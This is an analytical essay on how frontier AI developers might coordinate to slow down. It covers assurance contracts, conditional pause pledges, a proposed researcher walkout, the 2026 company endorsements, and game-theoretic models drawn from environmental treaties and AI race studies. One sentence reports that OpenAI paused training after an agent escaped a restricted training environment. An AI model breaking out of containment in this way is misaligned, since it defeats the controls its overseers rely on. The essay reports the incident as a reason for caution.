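A larger difficulty is that the payment helps persuade only developers that already want the pledge to succeed. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on LessWrong, argues that such contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who value the good above a known minimum. Frontier developers are few and easy to identify, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a company that is behind may value its chance to overtake more than the added safety. A payment of 1 will not persuade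 it to accept a pledge that would leave it 5 worse off. It might sign for the money if it was sure the pledge would fail, but then the funder would have paid without gaining any safety.

Even without a payment, a simple assurance contract can help test whether a company is sincere. A company that says it would hold back if its rivals did can sign a contract that requires exactly that. If it refuses, it has to explain whether it objects to the wording, the list of signers or the idea itself. But a contract under negotiation also gives developers a reason to wait. A company that would have introduced thirty days of testing on its own might delay it until its rivals have signed, so that it has something to bargain with.

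### Joining and staying

A crowdfunding campaign has largely solved its problem once it reaches its target, because it can then collect the money. When enough developers have signed a safety pledge, they must still keep testing their models for as long as the pledge lasts, and each one could save money by stopping.

Suppose the cost of 4 and the gain of 10 in the example recur every month. All six developers have signed, and one of them secretly stops its outside testing. While the other five carry on, it gets 10 a month instead of 6. The unanimity rule made its signature necessary but doesn't give it a reason to keep testing after everyone has signed. The failure payment doesn't either, since the organiser owes it only if too few developers sign.

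The contract could apply the threshold continuously, so that it binds the signers only while all six comply. A developer that cheats then gets 10 a month until the others find out, and nothing after that. If the pledge has twelve months left, complying throughout is worth 72, so cheating is worth more only if it stays hidden for more than about seven months. With three months left, it needs to stay hidden for only slightly less than two months. Klosko objected that in a large society nobody might notice whether one person had contributed. There are only a few frontier developers, but others can't see much of their safety work.

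A continuous threshold also has the main problem of release clauses, which is that a single breach releases everyone. If the contract tolerates one breach, each of the six developers has a reason to be the one that cheats. If it keeps binding the others no matter how many cheat, the cheaters keep benefiting at their expense. Tabarrok avoids the problem by assuming that someone enforces the contract. Without an enforcer, developers need another reason to keep the pledge after signing, such as a deposit they would lose by breaking it or a benefit open only to members that comply.

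## Conditional pauses and shared limits proposed for frontier AI

Since 2023, researchers, protesters and AI companies have proposed ways for frontier developers to slow down together. Few of these proposals specify, as an assurance contract would, how many developers must join before any of them has to act. In many of their statements, the companies call on someone else to act, usually the US government.

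### Pausing when any model fails a test

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is an early proposal that the legal publication Lawfare calls the most developed of its kind. Under the proposal, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed a test, its developer would pause further work on it, and the other developers would pause work on similar models. They would investigate the dangerous capability, add safeguards, and resume work once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

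The scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or hire a common auditor whose findings would bind them all. In the fourth, the law would require them to test and pause. The versions carry different risks under competition law.

Suppose developer A's new model fails a test for help with biological weapons. Under an ordinary safety framework, A would have to stop work alone while its competitors B and C gained on it. Under coordinated pausing, B and C stop similar work too, so A loses less by admitting the failure. This could relieve some of the pressure that Karnofsky felt to reach convenient conclusions about Anthropic's models. But B and C would have a reason to argue that their own models are not similar to A's, and a developer with much weaker models could keep working and catch up.

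Coordinated pausing is almost the reverse of a release clause, because one dangerous model requires every participating developer to pause. It also differs from an assurance contract, because the duty to pause depends on a test result rather than the number of signers. If only two developers joined, they could have to pause while all the others continued.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar with an official body in charge. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he wants the government to create a US standards body, and developers to share new models with it thirty days before launch. If the body found major risks, the frontier developers could coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis did not offer to pause Google's work until the body exists.

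### Asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does

According to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), the protest group Stop The AI Race wants every major lab's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". The writer Robin Sloan joined the group's July 2026 march in San Francisco because this demand seemed so elegant.

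Stop The AI Race made this the main request of a protest at Google DeepMind in September 2025. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) announced a march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for March 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. These were small protests, as Trazzi, the organiser, expected about 140 people in March and about 200 in July.

The phrase "does the same" is ambiguous. If it means that the other labs pause, every chief executive could make the promise and keep it without any lab pausing, because each would be waiting for the others. If it means that the other labs make the same commitment, they must all pause once the last one commits, as in an assurance contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed.

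Trazzi seems to have the second meaning in mind. exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race* quotes him as saying that once everyone agrees on the conditional pause, "we can enforce this". Stop The AI Race's (2026) announcement for March also mentions independent auditors who would ensure compliance. A fixed start date, such as thirty days after the last commitment, would remove the ambiguity.

Hassabis has given the most favourable answer so far. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so", he replied, as quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence came close.

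The protesters called Hassabis's answer a first step and said it was now the turn of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. But he was answering a hypothetical question about what he would advocate, and he did not promise that Google would stop. Trazzi himself argues that what a chief executive "expects" to do is not a commitment.

Amodei gave a weaker answer at Davos. He said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were involved. That condition cannot be met while other companies are competing. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants development to slow down instead, so he is unlikely to make the promise the protesters want.

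Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety commitments, suggested a broader version in which companies would promise to take burdensome safety steps if assured that all the others would too. These steps could include security measures or outside testing as well as pauses. A company might find it easier to agree to thirty days of testing than to an open-ended pause.

Both ideas require everyone to join, so one refusal can block them. Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The July protesters also wanted the condition to include China. While Zuckerberg or the Chinese developers refuse, another chief executive could promise a conditional pause at little commercial cost, because the promise would never take effect. Even a signed promise would therefore be weak evidence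 that a company was willing to stop.

### A conditional walkout by researchers

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed that researchers act without their employers. Each signer would "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier lab in the world signed. During that time, signers could take a holiday or do any work that did not advance AI capabilities. The proposal did not specify K or N. A survey would first ask employees whether they would sign any version and, if not, why.

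This proposal has the form of an assurance contract. It sets a threshold, a duty and a duration, and nobody has to walk out if one lab falls short of the threshold. But it binds employees rather than developers, and the staff of the least worried lab can block the walkout.

The July petition *Pacing the Frontier* gives some idea of how likely such a pledge is to reach its threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the first day:

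| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

If N were 100, these three companies would have passed the threshold, but Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. The employee totals include people who do no research, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. But signing meant only making a request to the government, and presumably far fewer people would promise to stop work for months, especially in a public pledge that would reveal their names to their employer even if it failed. An organiser could reduce that risk by keeping the names secret until every lab had reached N.

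A walkout might also slow AI less than its supporters hope. A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that progress may depend more on resources than on researchers. AI is also taking over some of the researchers' work. Axios reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. The remaining staff might therefore keep much of the work going, though they could lack the people who decide which experiments to run.

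### Calls to build a way of slowing down

On 4 June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* reports that the company thought the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic said that a real pause would need several major companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules they could verify. It did not promise to join a pause that met these conditions.

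In July, *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government only to back international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses the statement, stresses that it asks the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. This allowed people to sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. OpenAI offered only to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other labs and the open-source community. Neither endorsement obliges the company to slow down once the tools exist.

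The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. The objection is stronger against the chief executives who signed than against their employees because, while the government decides, the chief executives could at least promise to slow down if their rivals do.

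Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the statement plays down the danger. He objects in particular to phrases such as "emerging risks", which could mean today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it attracted more signers. The signers of a petition can disagree about what they are preparing for, but an assurance contract has to specify when developers must stop work and for how long.

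### The endorsements of 12 September

Amodei then wrote in an essay that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival developers supported him within nine hours. Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, wrote, "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis thought that the essay pointed in the right direction but that "the details need working through".

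None of these endorsements specified a rate of progress, a date or a condition. Altman later said AI would keep advancing rapidly, though more slowly "than it otherwise could", because safety work has significant costs. By that standard, a company could claim to be pacing itself whenever it spent time on safety.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said he would otherwise conclude that they wanted regulation that favoured them, or that the whole thing was an election-season trick. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman had welcomed a federal framework but had said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety.

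Both companies have since reported slowing some work without a promise from their rivals. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay in November. OpenAI reports that in September it paused training and testing of its strongest models after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment. The protesters turned to local government, and Trazzi announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to enforce a pause in the city.

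### Amodei's limits on the pace of AI

Amodei's September plan had three parts. Anthropic committed itself only to the part it could introduce alone, embedded evaluators. The other two depend on governments.

Under one proposal, democratic governments and AI companies would together govern the pace of development. Amodei hoped that the leading developers could agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In November he proposed putting such limits into law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help.

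The remaining part is coordination with China and other authoritarian states. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

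Until China joins, Amodei would let democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and Chinese developers keep their present speed. If the Americans stop completely, they lose the lead in six months. If they drop to half speed, it lasts a year. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If the Americans dropped to half speed and Chinese developers slowed to three quarters of their present speed as a result, the lead would last two years.

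Amodei's plan resembles a release clause in that the Americans' restraint would end when a rival got too close, whether or not the danger had passed. But governments would set the limits, so a single company could not decide for itself that the lead had become too small.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

Amodei's speed limits concern how fast AI improves, whereas OpenAI has proposed limits on what it can do. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

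The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. Taken literally, the promise is unconditional because it does not depend on what rivals do, but it is hard to say what would break it. The shared limits could provide a test, but they are still only a proposal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman's post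 does not set the first limit, say who would check compliance, or say what would happen if a developer broke the rules.

OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. But it has not said whether it would observe a limit that only Anthropic and Google had accepted, so those two companies cannot tell what an agreement between them would achieve.

### How close the proposals come to an assurance contract

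| Proposal | Who must act | How many must join | What starts the duty | If too few join | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Participating developers | No fixed number | A model fails a danger test | Members may pause while outsiders continue | A common auditor, in one version |
| Conditional pause | Major AI companies | All of them | The others pause, or promise to | Nobody has to pause | Independent auditors |
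| Researcher walkout | Individual employees | N at each frontier lab | Every lab reaches N | Nobody has to walk out | Anyone can count public signatures |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government, by request | No threshold | No duty | Not applicable | Tools still to be developed |
| Endorsements of 12 September | Nobody specific | No threshold | No duty | Not applicable | Nobody named |
| Amodei's limits | Developers, under rules made with governments | China's participation would allow stricter limits | Progress becomes too fast | Democracies slow only as far as their lead allows | Evaluators and governments |
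| OpenAI's limits | Developers that agree | No number given | A model reaches a capability threshold | No answer given | Nobody named |

No frontier developer appears to have signed a pledge that takes effect once a stated number of participants have joined. The researcher walkout is closest in form, but it would bind employees, not developers. Among the proposals for developers, the conditional pause is closest, provided that a promise from every company is enough to start it. Coordinated pausing would need only an added rule that it takes effect once, say, four developers have joined. Amodei's legislation would not need a threshold, because a law also binds companies that object to it.

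The companies and their critics also disagree about how many developers would need to take part. The protesters want every major lab in the world, while Anthropic's June report called for several companies in several countries. Each developer could set its own threshold for the number of participants it requires, as in the conditional contribution mechanism described earlier. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI each set a threshold of four, a pledge could take effect even if Meta refused to join. The leaders of those four companies all endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, but they would have to accept that Meta and the Chinese developers could continue at full speed.

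## The case that an agreement lasts only if membership pays

An AI developer that has signed a safety pledge can save money by abandoning it while still benefiting from the other signatories' safeguards. Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties since the early 1990s. No world government can make a country sign a treaty or stay in one, so a treaty lasts only if it is a self-enforcing agreement, meaning one that its members prefer to keep.

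*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that self-enforcing environmental agreements can do little better than no agreement when many countries share a resource. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) found that stable groups exist but tend to include only a fraction of the countries that negotiate.

An agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) traces the two conditions to 1983 research on price-fixing cartels. Like an agreement, a cartel can lose members, because a firm outside it enjoys the high price without having to cut its own sales.

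### Why only four of ten developers would stay

Suppose there are ten developers. A developer that adopts strong safeguards loses 1, but every developer, including itself, gains 0.3. A developer acting alone would lose more than it gained, so it doesn't adopt them. The members of an agreement do whatever is best for them as a group. Each member that complies loses 1 and brings the group 0.3 per member, so compliance is worthwhile only with at least four members (4 × 0.3 = 1.2).

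| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | – | 2.7 | 20 |

With four members, no member leaves, because the other three would then stop complying and the leaver would lose its 0.2. No other developer joins, because each gets 1.2 outside the agreement and would get only 0.5 as the fifth member. With five or more members, each does better by leaving. The only stable agreement that achieves anything therefore has four members, although each of the ten developers would get 2 if they all complied.

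Agreements attract the fewest members when full membership would bring the largest gains. If each developer's safeguards were worth 0.6 to everyone, two members would be enough to make compliance worthwhile, and the other eight would stay out, even though each developer would gain 5 if all ten joined. If the safeguards were worth only 0.11, the agreement would need all ten and all ten would stay, but each would gain just 0.1. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) proves more generally that nearly all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small.

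The limit is much the same when members can choose how much to do, not just whether to comply. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, published an example in which ten identical countries decide how much pollution to cut. The stable group has three members and raises the ten countries' combined benefit from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

These results are less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because there are far fewer frontier developers than countries. If the example had five developers instead of ten, the stable group would still have four, which is most of the industry. The value of that agreement would depend on how much harm the fifth developer could do alone.

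### When the threat to stop is believable

In the group of four, members stay because the agreement would collapse if one left. Release clauses rely on the same threat. If all ten developers signed and each promised to drop its safeguards as soon as anyone left, leaving would reduce a developer's payoff from 2 to 0, so none would leave.

The remaining nine, however, would not want to carry out the threat, because they would get 1.7 each by keeping their safeguards and nothing by dropping them. They would probably agree to overlook the departure, so a developer that foresaw this could leave safely. The threat is believable with four members because the remaining three would be better off dropping their safeguards.

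Barrett uses this point to explain why repeated games give more optimistic results. If players decide separately, the threat to stop cooperating can sustain cooperation among any number of sufficiently patient players, since nobody wants to cooperate alone, but if they can meet and renegotiate, the threat works only in small groups. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts Barrett's pessimistic view with a more optimistic one, in which an agreement among all countries can be stable. In the example, all ten developers would stay if each believed that a single departure would end the agreement.

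Barrett warns against applying his theory carelessly to companies. If the law lets firms cooperate, they can sign a contract that courts can enforce. If the law forbids cooperation, they may be unable to negotiate openly, which makes it less plausible that they would act as a group. Release clauses might then deter breaches more effectively, because rivals that cannot talk to each other cannot easily agree to forgive one.

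### Paying members to stay

In a group of five or more, a developer that joins gives up 1 and gets back 0.3 from its own safeguards. A members-only benefit of 0.7 would make up the difference, and anything larger would make joining better than staying out. If the benefit is 0.8 and all ten developers are members, each gets 2.8, while a developer that left would get 2.7. A penalty of 0.8 on outsiders would have the same effect on the decision to join.

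A benefit that members receive only while they comply also gives them a reason not to cheat, as long as others can detect cheating. Barrett argues that an agreement able to deter its members from leaving needs nothing more to deter breaches, because the worst a member can do by cheating is what it would do after leaving.

The members could try to pay others to join. A fifth member would raise the payoffs of the original four by 0.3 each, or 1.2 altogether, so they could afford to pay it 0.7. But a five-member agreement would survive if one member left, so each of the original four could get 1.2 by leaving, compared with 0.325 by staying and contributing to the payment. Carraro and Siniscalco likewise find that payments funded by the members can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment.

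### Trade penalties in environmental treaties

Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argues that treaties must change countries' incentives so that cooperating is in their interest, and that most fail to do so. One of the few successes is the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and which nearly every country has joined. It restricts trade between members and non-members, and Barrett argues that these restrictions deter free riders. He also stresses that such a treaty works only if the underlying costs and benefits are favourable, so the trade restrictions may explain only part of its success.

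The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable penalty. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but gave up on its target. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) also describes three European offers that depended on what other rich countries did but carried no penalty for refusing. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax if the others adopted one too. They refused, and it dropped the tax. Before Kyoto it offered to cut emissions by 15% if they did the same, and eventually agreed to 8%. In 2007 the European Union promised a 20% cut whatever happened and a 30% cut if others matched it. Barrett did not expect this to change other countries' behaviour, given the earlier refusals.

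His example of an agreement that does work is the World Trade Organization. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the organisation ruled against them. The ruling entitled the European Union to retaliate, and it prepared tariffs on politically sensitive products such as Florida citrus fruit. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Neither side considered leaving the organisation, because membership gave them access to each other's markets.

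In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed using trade in the same way against climate change. Members of his club would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A small tariff tends to benefit the country that imposes it, so members would have no reason to exempt a country that refused to join. By contrast, a developer that uses a release clause punishes a careless rival by making the world more dangerous for both of them.

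Nordhaus tested the club in a model with fifteen regions, four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At a price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff was enough for nearly all of them. In one example with a price of $25, joining without a tariff would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff, the country would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside the club than outside.

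At a target carbon price of $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. With medium tariffs, the $100 target led to a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target. Most regions preferred to stay out and pay the tariff, which hurt them less because there were so few members. A safety agreement could fail in the same way if it required far more of its members than its benefits were worth.

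Nordhaus calls his club an idealised blueprint. The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate with their own tariffs, and the plan would need changes to international trade law. The Montreal Protocol is better evidence that trade penalties on outsiders can work in practice, although it covered a much narrower set of products.

A later version of the club, by Iverson (2024), gives countries an incentive to lead. A second tier of countries must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs, so first-tier countries know that others will follow when they raise their own prices. This is a matching clause with a penalty. In the model, only the United States and the European Union form the first tier, but emissions fall four and a half times as much as they would without coordination, though this is only a third of the efficient reduction.

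### Models of AI races

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled what happens when AI developers can punish each other for breaking a promise. Two developers race for a large prize. In each round, each works either safely, which is slower and costs more, or unsafely, which may cause a disaster that wipes out that developer's winnings. Over time, developers copy the strategies that have earned the most.

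If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is below 33%, the two developers earn more together by working unsafely, and they do so. Above 78%, they work safely without any agreement. Between those levels, they would earn more together by working safely, but unsafe work spreads.

Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to work safely. A developer that breaks the promise is slowed down as punishment, either by its partner, which may lose some speed too, or by an outside institution. Refusing to promise carries no penalty. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful strategy is to promise, work safely with a partner that also promises, punish cheats, and work unsafely with anyone who refuses. This strategy combines a release clause with a penalty for cheating, and it makes unsafe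 work much rarer. If punishing slows the punisher too much compared with the cheat, some cheats survive.

The result supports penalties for breaking a promise, but the model assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. Because of that assumption, unsafe work can be best for both developers when the risk is as high as 30%, and a signer can answer a refusal with unsafe work of its own without endangering anyone else. Both conclusions would be much harder to defend if a disaster harmed everyone.

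*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower speed. A disaster ends both firms' profits. It can happen only once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and the risk may then grow with the gap. The outcome depends on how the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous it is to race, compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, *α* measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* measures how much its rival's progress lowers them.

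With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, two firms that start level cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and holding back can both be stable, as in the assurance game described earlier. Above 1, holding back is stable and always racing is not. Faster safety research makes holding back easier to sustain, while models that companies keep hidden internally can make it harder.

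Some agreements may therefore need no inducement, if companies believe racing puts enough of their own profits at risk. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profits, so any concern for the rest of society would also help. But the model has only two firms, and both know how large the danger is. Real developers disagree about that, and a company that thinks the danger is slight will act as if the danger were below the lower cutoff.

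Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary pledges. In Gan's model, three developers share the risk of catastrophe, but the one that arrives first is most likely to win a commercial prize. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. If the developers race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The inputs are illustrative, and Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

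A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold in this model, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. If only one developer kept the pledge, the others would cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. The risk would still fall to 57%, but that drop is only 27% of the reduction that a rule for everyone would achieve.

Gan's formulas can also be used to estimate roughly how large an inducement would have to be. When all three developers follow the common rule, a developer that arrives a month early raises its expected payoff by about 2.7%. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $27 billion for each month it gives up. If the risk of racing is 25% instead of 75%, the figure is about 0.5%, or $5 billion. It is lower because Gan assumes the same racing speed in both cases, and when the risk is smaller, a weaker contest for the prize is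 enough to explain that speed.

An agreement could instead reduce what a developer gains by leaving. If all developers published their research findings at once, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the coordinated pace without being paid. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would also read whatever was published. A Windfall Clause would also make winning less valuable. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits more broadly.

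Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. If the audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, and it would fall further if the developers did not respond by racing faster.

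The developer that is behind may need the largest incentive. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who played a simplified AI race took their opponent's previous choice into account, and players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A game cannot reproduce how a company's board makes decisions, but the result fits the earlier models in which the developer that is behind refuses to slow down.

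### What membership could offer AI developers

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for penalties between countries on the grounds that careful developers have a competitive advantage if breaking an agreement has worse consequences than keeping it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to pool research among members of an AI treaty and to restrict trade in AI products with countries that lack a safety certificate. Companies could not impose trade restrictions themselves, but an industry agreement might offer other benefits only to its members.

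How large a benefit must be to keep a developer in the agreement depends on what the agreement demands. Suppose thirty days of outside testing cost a developer $500 million, as in the earlier example. If the developer recovered 30% of that through its own lower risk, the benefit would have to be worth at least $350 million. A delay of several months would cost far more. The last column of the table is a judgement, since the value of each benefit would depend on its terms.

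| Benefit | Who controls it | Can outsiders be excluded? | Could it cover the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat intelligence | Developers and security agencies | Yes, for a while | Only for cheap safeguards |
| Shared safety techniques | The developers that invent them | Only until someone publishes them | Only for cheap safeguards |
| Government contracts | Governments | Yes | Perhaps for testing, but hardly for a long delay |
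| Computing access | Chipmakers, cloud companies and governments | Yes, unless they have their own supply | Possibly even for a delay |
| Liability protection | Legislators and courts | Yes | Yes, if developers expect large claims |
| Insurance | Insurers, and legislators if they make it compulsory | Yes, but outsiders may go without | Probably only if the law requires cover |

Access to computing is the strongest candidate for a benefit reserved for members, because a frontier developer cannot train its next model without it. Nvidia has already signed the White House accord, but none of the accord's four layers of controls limits whom it may supply. A chipmaker normally loses money by refusing a customer, but while chips are scarce it could sell the same chips to members and lose little. Losing access would hurt Google, which designs its own chips, less than a developer that buys or rents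 all of its chips.

Governments can easily reserve contracts for members, but they also want the best models. If the strongest model belonged to an outsider, a defence ministry might make an exception, and developers would know this in advance. A company that sells mostly to consumers would also lose little without government contracts.

Legislators could protect members from some lawsuits as long as they kept to the agreement. This protection would most benefit the developers that expected the largest claims, and their participation may matter most. But victims would have to bear their own losses in those cases, and a protected developer would have less reason to do more than the agreement required. A narrower law could treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care and leave courts free to decide otherwise.

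Insurers could charge members lower premiums if the agreement reduced the number of claims. But they would have trouble pricing the worst catastrophes, which could cost more than any insurer can pay. A rich developer could also go without insurance, so a discount would matter much more if the law required developers to be insured.

Developers control threat intelligence and safety techniques, so they could start sharing these without waiting for a law. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that pause AI development together. In the model, the country that is behind matches the leader's safety research for as long as both comply, which cuts the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%. This makes cooperation more beneficial and breaking the agreement less tempting, so the agreement lasts longer.

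The drawback is that this help gives developers a reason to join only if members withhold it from outsiders. If members discovered a new way to steal model weights and warned only each other, an outsider would be easier to steal from, and the thief could use the stolen model against the members too. Members would therefore have good reason to share the warning, and a developer that expected them to do so would gain little by joining.

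## Is the danger set by the least careful developer?

A release clause depends on the third premise of the marginal-risk argument, that a careful developer adds little danger by lowering its safeguards once a rival lacks them. This premise holds if the least careful developer alone determines how much danger everyone faces, but not if each developer adds a danger of its own. Economists have studied both situations since the 1980s, using examples such as sea walls and software.

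### Three rules for combining efforts

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island whose residents each build a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the resident who builds least determines how safe everyone is, which is called the weakest-link rule. Under the summation rule, everyone's efforts add up, as when neighbours pay into a common fund. Under the best-shot rule, only the highest effort counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit saves the city.

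Hal Varian later applied the same rules to the reliability of computer systems. *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022) gives software examples. A program's correctness can depend on the one developer who introduces bugs, the search for vulnerabilities depends on the total effort of all the testers, and the design depends on the best architect. Under the summation rule, whoever gains most from the work relative to its cost does all of it.

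Suppose developers A, B and C each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and D has a 5% chance. The table shows the total risk if the chance rises to 1% each for A, B and C. In the best-shot row, each percentage is instead the risk that remains after that developer's defences, and the best defence protects everybody.

| Rule | No change | A slips to 1% | A, B and C slip to 1% |
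|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Independent accidents | 5.3% | 6.1% | 7.8% |
| Best shot | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |

### Independent accidents

The middle row assumes that any developer can cause the catastrophe alone and that an accident at one makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. The world escapes only if all four avoid disaster, so the total risk is 1 minus the product of their chances of avoiding it:

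1 − 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.95 ≈ 5.3%

When the risks are small, the total is almost the same as their sum. D accounts for nearly all of it, but A still matters. If A's risk rises to 1%, the total rises to 6.1%. Over ten years at these rates, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 42% to 47%.

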